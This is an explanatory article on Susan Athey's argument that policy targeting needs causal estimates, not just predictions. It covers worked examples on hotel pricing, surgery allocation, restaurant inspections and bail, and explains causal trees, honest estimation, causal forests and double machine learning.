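# Susan Athey's argument that policy problems need causal inference, not just prediction

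## What did Athey argue?

The economist Susan Athey has argued since 2015 that deciding whom to help requires knowing what the help would change, not just who is likely to do badly. Governments, hospitals and firms use machine learning to predict who is likely to drop out of college, fall ill or miss a loan payment, and many of them then direct help to the people at highest predicted risk. What the help would change is a question of cause and effect, and answering it takes different methods from prediction and often different data.

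Athey holds the Economics of Technology chair at Stanford and in 2007 won the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for American economists under forty. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' profile *Susan Athey*, she was consulting chief economist of Microsoft for six years and chief economist of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 2022 to 2024.

Athey put the argument to computer scientists in August 2015, at the KDD conference on data mining in Sydney. The dblp bibliography page *21st KDD 2015* lists her talk, *Machine Learning and Causal Inference for Policy Evaluation*, as one of four keynotes, with two pages in the proceedings. In the abstract, she wrote that statisticians, economists and epidemiologists had built methods for estimating the impact of a policy change, such as a new minimum wage or price, including changes that nobody had yet tried. Machine learning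 researchers had concentrated on prediction, with great practical success. The rest of the talk reviewed recent attempts to combine the two approaches.

Athey's three-page article *Beyond Prediction: Using Big Data for Policy Problems* appeared on 3 February 2017 in *Science*, a journal for scientists in every field. It was part of a special section on prediction, which Jasny and Stone (2017), in *Prediction and its limits*, introduced with questions such as how to allocate limited resources and whether a country will descend into conflict. In the same section, Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, made almost the opposite complaint, that social scientists had looked for causal explanations and often ignored how well they predict. Two years later, Athey (2019) restated her case at length for economists in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*.

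### How to test a prediction

Supervised machine learning fits a model to cases with known outcomes so that it can predict the outcomes of new cases. A college might take the records of 10,000 former students and fit a model that estimates a student's probability of dropping out based on grades and attendance. In symbols, the model estimates μ(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome Y among people with characteristics x.

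To test the model, the college holds back 2,000 of the records as a test set and compares the predictions for those students with what they did. It does this because a very flexible model can match the other 8,000 records almost perfectly and still predict badly for new students. Athey points out that this procedure requires few assumptions. The cases must be independent, and the relationship between characteristics and outcomes must be the same in the test set as in the data used to fit the model. Nobody has to understand why attendance predicts dropping out. According to Chipman (2017) in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, Stanford's account of the *Science* article, prediction problems are simple because anyone can measure an algorithm's performance on test data, so in a stable environment it hardly matters how or why the algorithm works.

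### Why an effect is harder to test

Suppose the college now considers texting students a reminder to re-enrol. The reminder is a treatment, the general word for any action whose effect we want to know. Each student has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the reminder and Y(0) without it, and the treatment effect for that student is Y(1) − Y(0). The college sees only one of the two outcomes, so it can't tell whether a student who got the text and re-enrolled would have done so anyway.

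So no test set contains the true effects. An analyst can check a predicted dropout against a real one, but can't check an estimated treatment effect in the same way. The analyst has to compare groups of people instead, and the comparison can be distorted by a confounder, which is something that influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. In the slides *Counterfactual Inference*, Athey uses online advertising as an example. An advertiser shows car ads to people who have visited car review sites. Those people buy more cars than others do, but they were interested in cars before they saw any ad, so simply comparing the two groups' purchases overstates the ads' effect. If the analyst can see the same browsing history as the advertiser, comparing people with similar histories may correct this bias, and assigning the ads at random would prevent it.

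Economists distinguish this problem from having too few records. An effect is identified if an analyst with unlimited records of a given kind could learn it. Suppose every visitor to a review site saw the ad and nobody else did. Ten million more records of that kind would still include no interested person who had not seen the ad, so the analyst still could not learn its effect. Athey told Chipman that "some problems simply aren't solvable with more data or more complex algorithms." Identification always depends on some assumption, such as that the treatment was random or that the analyst has recorded every confounder. As Athey notes, data of the same kind generally cannot refute such an assumption. Checking the estimate on a test set does not help either, because if the assumption is false, the estimate is wrong in the same way in both halves of the data.

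### The hotel example

Athey's main example in the chapter is a hotel chain with two questions. The first is how full its competitors are. They publish their prices but not their occupancy. This is a prediction problem, and the chain can predict occupancy well from prices because hotels raise them as they fill up.

The chain would also like to know how its own occupancy would change if it reprogrammed its pricing software to charge 5 percent more in all circumstances. If it used a model fitted to past prices and occupancy to answer this second question, the model would imply that higher prices attract guests, a conclusion nobody would draw from the first finding.

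Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. On a quiet night a hotel charges $100 and is 50 percent full. On a festival night it charges $200 and is 90 percent full. The true effect of price is to lose 0.1 percentage points of occupancy for every extra dollar, and a festival by itself adds 50 points, so that

occupancy = 60 − 0.1 × price + 50 × festival,

where festival is 1 on festival nights and 0 on others. An analyst who has only prices and occupancy will draw the line that fits best. Price goes up by $100 when there is a festival, so the line credits each dollar with a hundredth of the festival's 50 points, and the slope comes out as −0.1 + 50/100 = +0.4. A rival analyst somehow knows the true slope of −0.1 and draws the best line that has it.

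| | Quiet night, $100 | Festival night, $200 | Quiet night at $105 | Festival night at $210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True occupancy | 50% | 90% | 49.5% | 89% |
| Best-fitting line: 10 + 0.4 × price | 50% | 90% | 52% | 94% |
| Line with the true effect: 85 − 0.1 × price | 75% | 65% | 74.5% | 64% |

On a test set of ordinary nights, the best-fitting line predicts occupancy perfectly, while the line with the true effect is off by 25 points every time. Anyone choosing by test score would reject the second line. But when the hotel raises its prices by 5 percent, the best-fitting line predicts gains of 2 and 4 points, and occupancy actually falls by half a point and one point. The line with the true effect predicts both changes correctly, though it is still wrong about the level of occupancy.

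Athey states the conclusion for any model that contains the true effect, but strictly it holds only if the records leave out at least some of the demand. An analyst who had recorded the festivals could in principle have a model that both fits well and has the right price effect. But recording the festivals would not be enough to identify that effect here, because this hotel never charges $200 on a quiet night or $100 during a festival. The records fit the true account, but they fit equally well an account in which price has no effect and a festival adds 40 points, or one in which each dollar subtracts half a point and a festival adds 90. Ten nights of records cannot distinguish between these accounts, and adding millions more of the same kind would not help.

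Nights on which the price changed for some reason unrelated to demand could show how price affects bookings. The hotel could create such nights by varying its prices at random. If it can't, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that shifts the price but has no other connection with how many people want a room, such as a change in the firm's costs. They then use only the part of the variation in price that the cost explains. This deliberately discards information, and Athey remarks that a model of this sort often explains very little of the variation in outcomes, while an ordinary regression on the same data explains a lot. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* takes up the same problem with real data, estimating the causal effect of room prices from all the bookings, prices and algorithmic price recommendations of nine European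 hotels over 14 months.

Athey also had evidence that researchers would choose different models depending on how they tested them. With David Blei and others, she built models of what supermarket shoppers buy and scored them on how well they predicted the change in demand when a price changed midweek. They selected different models this way than they would have by overall fit.

The same error can cost customers money when firms act on it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses competing firms that each fit a demand curve to their own past prices, leaving out their rivals' prices. If the firms' prices tend to rise together, a firm that raises its price loses few customers because its rivals have raised theirs too. The firm then underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price and charges more than is in its own best interest. In the paper's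 model, the overcharge grows with the correlation between the firms' prices and disappears when that correlation is zero.

### One hundred places

Unlike the hotel, which makes one decision for everybody, a public programme usually has to choose among people, so prediction and effect differ in another way. In an invented example, a programme has 100 places and 200 candidates. In one group of 100, each person has an 80 percent risk of failing, which the programme would cut to 78 percent. In the other group, each person has a 40 percent risk, which the programme would cut to 25 percent.

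Without the programme, 120 people fail, 80 in the first group and 40 in the second. Risk-based targeting treats the people with the worst predicted outcomes first, so it gives every place to the first group and prevents 2 of the 80 failures there. Effect-based targeting treats the people with the largest estimated treatment effect first, so it gives every place to the second group and prevents 15 of the 40 failures there with the same budget.

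The risk model in this example correctly puts the two groups at 80 and 40 percent, and a better algorithm or more records of untreated people would only confirm those figures. To decide whom to treat, the agency needs to know the reductions of 2 and 15 points. It can only get these by comparing similar people with and without the programme, for instance by allotting some places by lottery. This is what Athey means when she writes that deciding who should receive a treatment requires different types of data from prediction.

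Targeting by risk can work as well as targeting by effect. If the programme cut everyone's risk by a quarter, it would prevent 20 failures in the first group and 10 in the second, and both rules would choose the same people. Whether risk and effect rank people alike depends on the programme, and an agency that has only predicted risks cannot tell. Athey found that businesses commonly ignored the distinction. She reports that, as of 2017, Facebook's tool for advertisers optimised for clicks rather than for the ad's effects. One of her examples in *Science* is that customers likely to leave a firm are not necessarily the ones a discount would keep.

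### Other gaps between a forecast and a decision

Even when a policy problem calls for a forecast, using one raises further difficulties. Athey's chapter describes several and cites the *Science* article as a summary of many of them.

Athey discusses interpretability, meaning whether people can understand what a model is doing. She warns that a short formula, which officials may prefer because it is easy to read, can still mislead. For example, parents' education, parents' income and a child's education tend to go together. If an analyst leaves income out of the model, the education variables pick up its influence, and a reader will think that education matters more than it does. Athey considers causal quantities easier to interpret because "the average effect of this treatment on this population" answers a definite question.

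Athey illustrates the problem of fairness with an employer who uses a predictive model to decide which applicants to interview. The model can make two kinds of error, inviting unsuitable people and passing over suitable ones. It is in general impossible to equalise both error rates between men and women, so somebody has to choose which matters more. She still expects machine-learning models to make the allocation of resources fairer, because algorithms can use far more information than people can, which reduces the need for stereotypes, and because a designer can impose a constraint on an algorithm more easily than on human judgement. In slides on *Machine learning, government, and policy analysis*, she lists fair treatment of citizens among the benefits of the technology and argues that people overreact to subjective impressions, such as a candidate having gone to their own college.

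This is her own forecast, and the reasons for it are plausible but not conclusive. One study in her chapter shows how unfair human decisions can be. Goel, Rao and Shroff used machine learning to predict whether a person stopped by the police would have a weapon, and found that among people frisked in similar circumstances, black people were much less likely than white people to have one. But extra information helps only if the recorded outcome is a fair measure. A model trained on which employees got promoted will reproduce any prejudice in the promotions, however much information it uses.

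Stability is the difficulty closest to the hotel problem. Machine-learning algorithms search through a great many possible relationships and keep whichever ones predict. Athey imagines a few years in which more cats than dogs appear with pianos in online videos. An algorithm would then treat a piano as a sign of a cat, and would do worse once dogs with pianos came into fashion. A technology firm that refits its models every day may hardly notice the change, but lenders and hospitals may keep one scoring model for years. An ideal causal model would be stable by definition, according to Athey's slides, but analysts often lack the data or the knowledge of the setting to build one.

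The people being scored can also change their behaviour. Some lenders in poor countries predict repayment from mobile-phone records. If visiting certain parts of a city improves the score, borrowers can go there without becoming any more able to repay. If an aid agency uses satellite images to find poor villages, villagers can alter their homes to look poorer from the air. Testing the model on old records won't reveal this problem, because nobody had a reason to game the score when those records were made. Athey left open how to build models that resist gaming.

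### What she did not claim

Athey describes a number of policy uses of prediction as successful, and her argument is not a case against it. She told Chipman that the spread of predictive tools to people without technical training was "a huge success story". When she says that machine learning neglects cause and effect, she makes an exception for bandit algorithms, which try out several treatments on successive people and shift towards the ones that work.

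Athey does not demand an experiment for every decision. A government could not randomly vary the minimum wage across the country, so analysts of such policies have to rely on observational data and assumptions they can defend.

Athey regards ordinary prediction as very useful when the environment is stable and the decision needs only a forecast. A hotel chain that wants to know how full its competitors are, for example, does not need a causal model. Prediction can also rule out some candidates for help. She expects general agreement that rich people should not receive poverty aid and that patients who will almost certainly die soon should not get a new hip. But predictions do not show who among the remaining candidates would gain most.

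## When is a prediction enough to decide on?

Some policy decisions need a good forecast but no estimate of a causal effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) named these decisions in *Prediction Policy Problems*, a few months before Athey's talk in Sydney. They argued that economists had neglected these problems because they were used to asking about causes, and that machine learning could now solve many of them.

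### Umbrellas and rain dances

In their example, one policymaker faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, while another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the second needs only the chance of rain.

To put this in general terms, let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the action, and π the payoff, which depends on both. The change in payoff from a little more of the action is

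dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) is the direct payoff of the action at a given level of rain. An umbrella is useful in a downpour and a nuisance in sunshine, so estimating its value requires predicting Y. The product (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀) is the payoff from changing the outcome. Here ∂π/∂Y is how much people gain from more rain, and ∂Y/∂X₀ is the action's causal effect on rain.

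Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ = 0. The product is therefore zero, and only the prediction part remains. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so ∂π/∂X₀ = 0 and only the causal part remains. In general, a policymaker has to estimate both parts. A decision is a pure prediction problem only if someone can justify setting ∂Y/∂X₀ to zero.

A forecaster can also use a model that an economist studying causes would reject. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one variable's coefficient at 4, give or take 10. The estimate is unbiased, but so noisy that shrinking it towards zero would improve the forecast. Machine-learning methods routinely shrink estimates in this way, with the amount set by testing on held-back data.

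The formula takes the payoff function π as known. Nobody needs a study to establish the causal fact that an umbrella keeps people dry. In medicine, the effect of a treatment is often much less certain.

### Hip and knee replacements

About 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, have a hip or knee replaced each year because of arthritis. The operation costs roughly $15,000, and recovery is painful and takes months. A patient who dies within a year goes through the recovery but gets little benefit, so the benefit of operating depends on how long the patient will live.

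Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 98,090 Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010. Of these, 1.4 percent died in the first month after surgery and another 4.2 percent in the next eleven months. The researchers predicted only the later deaths, because the operation may have caused some of the early ones. They fitted a model to two-thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest.

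They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest patients to other people. The replacements had seen doctors repeatedly for arthritis and had had physical therapy or joint injections, but no operation. The simulation started with candidates at the median predicted risk, not the lowest. Scaled up to all of Medicare, the results were:

| Patients replaced | Share who died 1–12 months after surgery | Futile operations averted | Money reallocated |
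|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | $30 million |
| Riskiest 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | $121 million |
| Riskiest 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | $158 million |
| Riskiest 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 | $185 million |

The paper's text gives the death rate of the riskiest 1 percent as 56 percent, not 43.5 percent. The lower figure is probably right, because it fits the same sentence's statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations. If 43.5 percent died, the share who survived is close to 56 percent.

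According to Chipman, Athey replied that the model shows who should not have surgery but not who would benefit most, which is a much harder question. Kleinberg and his co-authors had anticipated this objection in a footnote. Because the riskiest patients might also have the most to gain, the researchers checked how often patients had seen a doctor about joint pain, had physical therapy or received injections. None of these varied significantly with predicted risk. The researchers conceded that some operations may have followed a fracture, in which case waiting was hardly an option.

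Their argument holds for patients who are almost certain to die soon. A new hip benefits a patient over the years they live with it, so a short life limits the benefit however well the operation works. If even the largest possible benefit is below the cost, nobody needs to estimate the operation's effect. But the model did not identify a group of patients who were almost certain to die. More than half of the riskiest 1 percent survived the year. Giving the operations planned for the riskiest 10 percent to other patients would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

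Athey's objection holds for everyone short of that extreme. The data in the footnote show how much trouble patients had with their joints, but not how much surgery relieved it. A patient in severe pain with a 75 percent chance of surviving the year may gain more from a new knee than one in mild pain with a 97 percent chance, and a mortality model cannot compare those gains. The simulation also lacks an estimate of what surgery would do for each of the people it selects for surgery. It chooses them because they have symptoms and a reasonable life expectancy, and some of them may have turned surgery down.

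### Restaurant inspections

Restaurant inspections look more like the decision to carry an umbrella. Inspectors do not cause the problems they find, such as fruit flies, so a department that wants to find violations only needs to predict where they are.

In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (2019), Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues tested this with the City of Boston over eight weeks in early 2016. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their own district by how urgently each needed a visit. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more complex one used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with past violations and data from the review site Yelp. Every inspector received a list that mixed the top 15 restaurants from each ranking in random order. The researchers counted a minor violation, such as a building defect,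 as 1 point, a critical one as 2, and a risk factor for food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration, as 5.

| Ranking | Points per inspection | Share of top-ranked restaurants visited |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' judgment | 8.19 | 61% |
| Simple algorithm | 12.21 | 32% |
| Richer algorithm | 12.70 | 31% |

Both algorithms beat the inspectors by about half. The study found no clear difference between the two algorithms, but it was too small to rule out one that mattered. The inspectors visited the restaurants they had chosen themselves about twice as often as those the algorithms had chosen. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because nobody knows what the unvisited restaurants would have scored. The researchers checked whether inspectors had visited only the top of the algorithms' lists, and found small differences that could not explain the gap.

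Inspectors might have had good reasons to ignore the lists. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues looked for such reasons in a later version of the study, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*. They found little evidence that inspectors were saving travel time, catching up on overdue visits, or giving priority to serious violations or popular restaurants, and concluded that better predictions had not led to better decisions. All 29 inspection departments they interviewed left inspectors a great deal of discretion, and those that had tried sophisticated algorithms had gone back to simpler methods.

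Finding more violations may not prevent more illness, however. In the points system, five building defects count as much as one faulty refrigerator. More importantly, a visit prevents illness only if it changes what happens in the kitchen, so the decision again depends on ∂Y/∂X₀. The simple algorithm works because restaurants with many violations at past inspections tend to have many at the next one. A visit may change least at some of these restaurants, while an owner with a better record might fix everything after one warning. To learn where visits prevent illness, a department would have to vary its inspections at random and count later cases.

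Inspections may also keep restaurants clean by making owners fear a visit. If a department always followed predicted risk, owners with good records could relax. Glaeser and colleagues mention deterrence and fairness as further aims, but report that the health departments they spoke to put finding violations first. The experiment is good evidence for using prediction to find violations, but it did not measure illness.

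### Are pure prediction problems rare?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further than Athey. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person, such as risk scores for defendants and job applicants. They consider such systems illegitimate unless the developers can justify them. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight closely. They report finding no problem in which an analyst could identify the best intervention without causal modelling.

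One of their examples is a student with a high predicted risk of dropping out who is simply moving to another city. Another is about defendants who miss court dates. Reminders reduce missed appearances, but a court that uses a score to choose between jail and release may never consider sending reminders.

They also examine the hip and knee study in detail. Two patients with the same risk of death may recover at different speeds, and one may accept a risk that the other would refuse. They compare the study with a proposal to allocate kidneys by the years of life a transplant would add. The proposal failed partly because the score was inaccurate. When comparing two patients, the score would rank the one who lived longer below the other 32 percent of the time. They concede that their objection is weaker if doctors use the mortality model only to reconsider the riskiest 1 percent of operations.

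None of this shows how rare prediction problems are. Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases because the decisions were serious and the systems widespread, and their definition covers only decisions about individuals, so it leaves out restaurants. "The best intervention" is also a demanding standard, since an agency can improve on its present choices without finding the best one. Wang and colleagues' criticism is stronger against some of Kleinberg and colleagues' other examples. One is predicting which young people are at highest risk in order to target help. The help is supposed to change the outcome, so by Kleinberg and colleagues' own formula this is not an umbrella problem.

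Bail is a better example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a defendant in jail cannot skip court or commit a crime on the street. If Y(1) is the outcome when the defendant is jailed and Y(0) is the outcome when the defendant is released, then Y(1) = 0. The treatment effect Y(1) − Y(0) is therefore −Y(0), and ranking defendants by risk is the same as ranking them by the size of the effect. The decision still depends on a causal effect, but the judge already knows Y(1) and only needs a prediction of Y(0). This holds only until the trial, because the risk score doesn't measure whether time in jail makes people more likely to offend later.

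The same score can be enough for one decision and not for another. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts also use it to choose defendants for supervised release, which can mean anything from an electronic tag to counselling. Supervision may help some people and cause others to break its conditions, and the evidence on whether it works is mixed. The paper argues that prediction is enough if the institution already knows enough to estimate the costs and benefits of each option. It accepts that a society may want to help the neediest first even when others would gain more, but calls for officials to state that choice openly.

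In their view, an institution changes its policy whenever it starts using a predictor, and it should judge that change by what happens to people afterwards. The results so far vary. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect.

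### How an accurate model can do harm

Past treatment can distort a prediction. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did do well, but only because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. If a hospital gave them less care because of the score, it would remove the reason they did well.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out a case in which the model goes on looking accurate after the damage. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live long enough to make it worthwhile, which is the same reasoning as in the hip study. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the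 hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

A made-up example shows why nobody might notice. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy does nothing for the first group but raises six-month survival in the second from 20 to 40 percent. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

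| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The model's score improves even though twenty more people die, because the gap between the groups has widened. The score can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of them have one, so the groups become more alike and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then abandon a model that was saving lives.

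A calibration check tests whether, for example, 40 percent of the patients with a predicted survival of 40 percent do survive. It would flag the model in the radiotherapy example, but it would also flag the useful heart-attack model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

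The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. The paper reports simulations, not harm at an actual hospital, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often. Current standards may not catch it. In *From algorithms to action*, an earlier comment on cancer care, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) observe that a model can satisfy the American Joint Committee on Cancer's whole checklist and still lead to worse treatment. They recommend trials that give some groups of clinicians access to the model but not others and compare their patients' outcomes.

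This danger is smaller in the hip and knee study because arthritis surgery mainly relieves pain and the researchers excluded deaths in the first month. It would be greater for operations that prolong life, as surgery after a fracture may.

### The estimated returns

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, have since argued with Rambachan that predictive algorithms are among the best investments a government can make. Their 2024 paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculates the marginal value of public funds for four algorithms. This value is the benefit to the public divided by the net cost to the government. Economists set it at infinity when a policy saves the government more than it costs, and the paper finds that all four algorithms meet that condition.

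The detailed case is bail in New York City, where a simulation on past cases suggested that an algorithm could cut detentions before trial by up to 40 percent without increasing crime or missed court dates. The paper assumes that judges who see the algorithm's advice would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or about 1,000 fewer detentions a year. At about $34,500 per detention avoided, the city would save $34.5 million, compared with an assumed cost of $4 million to build and deploy the tool. Ludwig runs the research centre that helped the city develop the tool. The formal evaluation was still in progress in early 2024.

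The other cases are workplace safety inspections, tests for heart attacks, and the placement of college students in remedial or regular courses. Only the estimates for course placement come from a randomised trial. The algorithm used there cost $140 per student and saved the government $230 and the student $150. The estimated savings of $4.8 billion a year for heart-attack testing assume that doctors follow the algorithm's recommendations.

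These returns do not contradict Athey. In most of the cases the alternative is unaided human judgment, and ranking by risk can easily beat that while still doing worse than ranking by effect. The size of the shortfall depends on the problem. For workplace inspections, Ludwig and colleagues report in a footnote that targeting by predicted injuries would avert an estimated 15,934 serious injuries, compared with 16,524 if inspections were targeted by estimated effects. Prediction alone achieves 96 percent of the gain in that case, but calculating that share required an estimate of how many injuries inspections prevent.

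The authors recommend more research and testing of these programmes rather than expanding them straight away. They did not search systematically for their examples. An infinite value is also not unique to these programmes, since 19 of the 130 policies in a public library of such calculations have one. The authors acknowledge that a good algorithm may change nothing once officials have it. In Kentucky, judges at first followed a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. In Virginia, judges often overrode their tool, and researchers could detect no change in crime or jailing. Liu and colleagues, who cite the calculation, add that many local governments cannot build their own tools and have to use one from elsewhere. Its reported accuracy may not hold for their own population.

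## How can machine learning estimate effects instead of outcomes?

Machine learning can estimate treatment effects if analysts change what its algorithms search for and how they score the results. Athey described three themes that connect early attempts to do this in her Sydney talk.

The first was to divide the variables in a model into causal features, which a policy could change, and attributes, which stay fixed when the policy changes. For a college deciding whether to text reminders to its students, the reminder is a causal feature, while age and past grades are attributes. Which variables count as causal features depends on the decision. A room's price is a causal feature for the hotel that sets it, but only a clue for a rival guessing how full that hotel is.

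The second theme was that supervised machine learning, which is good at modelling how outcomes vary with attributes, can also model how an effect varies with them. The third was that cross-validation has to change. In cross-validation, analysts repeatedly fit a model to part of the data and keep the version that best predicts the rest. This requires knowing the true values, but a person's treatment effect is never observed.

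### Scoring a model without the true effects

Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, found a way round this problem for decision trees. A tree sorts people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same estimate. If τ is a person's true effect and τ̂ is the estimate for their group, the squared error is

(τ − τ̂)² = τ² − 2ττ̂ + τ̂².

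The first term is the same for every tree, so the analyst can drop it, and the last term is known. In the middle term, τ̂ is the same for everyone in a group, so the analyst only needs the group's average τ. In a randomised trial, the difference in average outcomes between the group's treated and untreated members is an unbiased estimate of that average. The analyst can therefore use held-back data to rank trees without observing any individual's effect.

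Analysts can also use a shortcut that works with ordinary prediction software. If half the people in a trial get the treatment, the analyst replaces each outcome Y with 2Y for treated people and −2Y for the others. The average of these new numbers is the treatment effect, but the numbers are noisy. In Athey and Imbens's simulations, the shortcut's squared error was about twice that of their own method in one setting and 3 to 5 percent larger in the other two.

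### How a causal tree chooses its groups

Athey and Guido Imbens developed the causal tree, which looks for groups in which a treatment has different effects. An invented trial shows how it differs from an ordinary tree. A college texts a reminder to a random half of 4,000 students. Of the students who get it, 53.5 percent re-enrol, compared with 46.5 percent of the others, so the average effect is 7 percentage points. The analyst uses 2,000 of the students to choose the groups and can split them once, either by age (younger or older) or by enrolment (full-time or part-time). All the groups are the same size.

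| | No split | Split by age | Split by enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who re-enrol | 50% | 30% and 70% | 50% and 50% |
| Effect of the reminder | 7 points | 7 and 7 points | 2 and 12 points |
| Ordinary tree's score | 2,500 | 2,900 | 2,500 |
| Causal tree's score before penalty | 49 | 49 | 74 |
| Penalty for noise | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Causal tree's final score | 39 | 32 | 54 |

The ordinary tree's score is the average of the squared re-enrolment rates. Because the overall rate is always 50 percent, this score rises only when the groups' rates differ more. The ordinary tree therefore splits by age, which predicts re-enrolment well but gives no information about whom the text helps.

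The causal tree squares the effects instead, and so prefers to split by enrolment. It also subtracts a penalty, because effects are harder to measure in small groups:

penalty = (2/N) × the sum over groups of [S₁²/p + S₀²/(1 − p)].

Here N is the number of students used to choose the groups, p is the share who got the text, and S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the outcome among treated and untreated members of a group. The outcome is 100 for students who re-enrol and 0 for those who drop out. The formula includes a 2 because noise enters both when the analyst chooses the groups and when the analyst uses the other students to estimate the text's effect in each group.

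Splitting by age lowers the causal tree's score from 39 to 32, so the tree would not make that split even if it were the only option. It might if age predicted re-enrolment much more accurately, because effects are easier to measure among people with similar outcomes.

Some earlier methods estimated an effect within each group but chose the groups by how well they predicted outcomes. In Athey and Imbens's simulations, trees built this way had 1.5 to 2.1 times the squared error of causal trees. The simulations favoured causal trees because all three settings included attributes that influenced outcomes but not effects. Athey and Imbens note that the older approach would do better where the same attributes influence both outcomes and effects.

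A causal tree can mislead because it is easy to read. Athey warns against concluding that attributes missing from the tree are unrelated to the effect. Part-time students may also be older or poorer, and one of those differences could be why the text helps them more. The college can still use the tree to decide whom to text, but the tree does not show that moving a student to part-time study would make the text work better.

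### Honest estimation

An analyst who tries hundreds of splits and keeps the most striking one will usually overestimate the difference between its two halves. If the rule is to split a group whenever the halves differ by more than 5 points, some pairs will pass only by chance, so the differences that pass will be too large on average.

Athey and Imbens use a method they call honest estimation, which splits the sample in half. The analyst uses a tree to choose the groups from one half, then measures the effect in each group with the other half. Chance patterns in the first half don't influence the second, so the analyst can treat the groups as if they had been fixed before the trial. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid no matter how many attributes the tree searched through.

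In the simulations, 90 percent confidence intervals from trees that used the same data for both steps contained the true effect only 80 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 90 percent for honest trees. But honest trees split the data, so they have a smaller sample for each step. When both kinds of tree had 1,000 cases in total, the trees that reused data had between 7 and 24 percent less squared error. An analyst who only wants the closest estimates may prefer them, but one who has to report how uncertain the estimates are needs honest trees.

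Honest estimation is especially useful for trials that have already finished. Researchers often have to name in advance the subgroups they will study, so that they cannot search the data for a favorable result. With an honest tree, they can search for subgroups afterwards and still report valid confidence intervals.

### Forests, residuals and rules

A single tree gives everyone in a large group the same estimate. Wager and Athey (2018) introduced the causal forest, which averages many honest causal trees, each grown on a different random subsample. To estimate the effect for a particular student, the forest weights each trial participant by how often that participant falls in the same group as the student, and compares treated and untreated participants using those weights. This gives more weight to people similar to the student, using the data to determine which kinds of similarity matter.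 Wager and Athey proved that in large samples the estimates follow a bell curve around the true effect, and showed how to estimate its width. A doctor can then test whether a drug's expected benefit for a patient exceeds its cost. Athey and others later used a causal forest in an experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid.

Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors proposed in 2017, estimates effects from data without random assignment. An ordinary prediction method can easily drop a confounder that is weakly related to the outcome but strongly related to the treatment, which biases the estimated effect. Double machine learning instead predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the recorded confounders, then regresses the errors in the outcome prediction on the errors in the treatment prediction. Suppose the hotel in the earlier example had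 charged either $90 or $110 on quiet nights and either $190 or $210 on festival nights, choosing between the two prices for reasons unrelated to demand. An analyst who knows when the festivals are predicts prices of $100 and $200. On nights when the price is $10 above the prediction, occupancy is 1 point below its prediction, which gives the true effect of −0.1 points per dollar. Small mistakes in either prediction have little effect on the estimate, because they affect it mainly through their product. As Athey explains, analysts can therefore use almost any machine-learning method for the two predictions, provided its mistakes shrink fast enough as the data grow.

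A third group of methods learns a treatment rule directly. The analyst specifies a set of acceptable rules, such as short decision trees that fit the budget, and the algorithm searches for the one with the best average outcome. This doesn't require estimating everyone's effect accurately, because only errors that change who gets treated matter. If a text is worth sending only when it adds at least 5 points, mistaking an effect of 12 points for one of 30 doesn't change the decision, but mistaking 2 for 6 leads to a text that isn't worth sending. Athey and Wager tightened the known limit on how far a learned rule can fall short of the best rule in the set.

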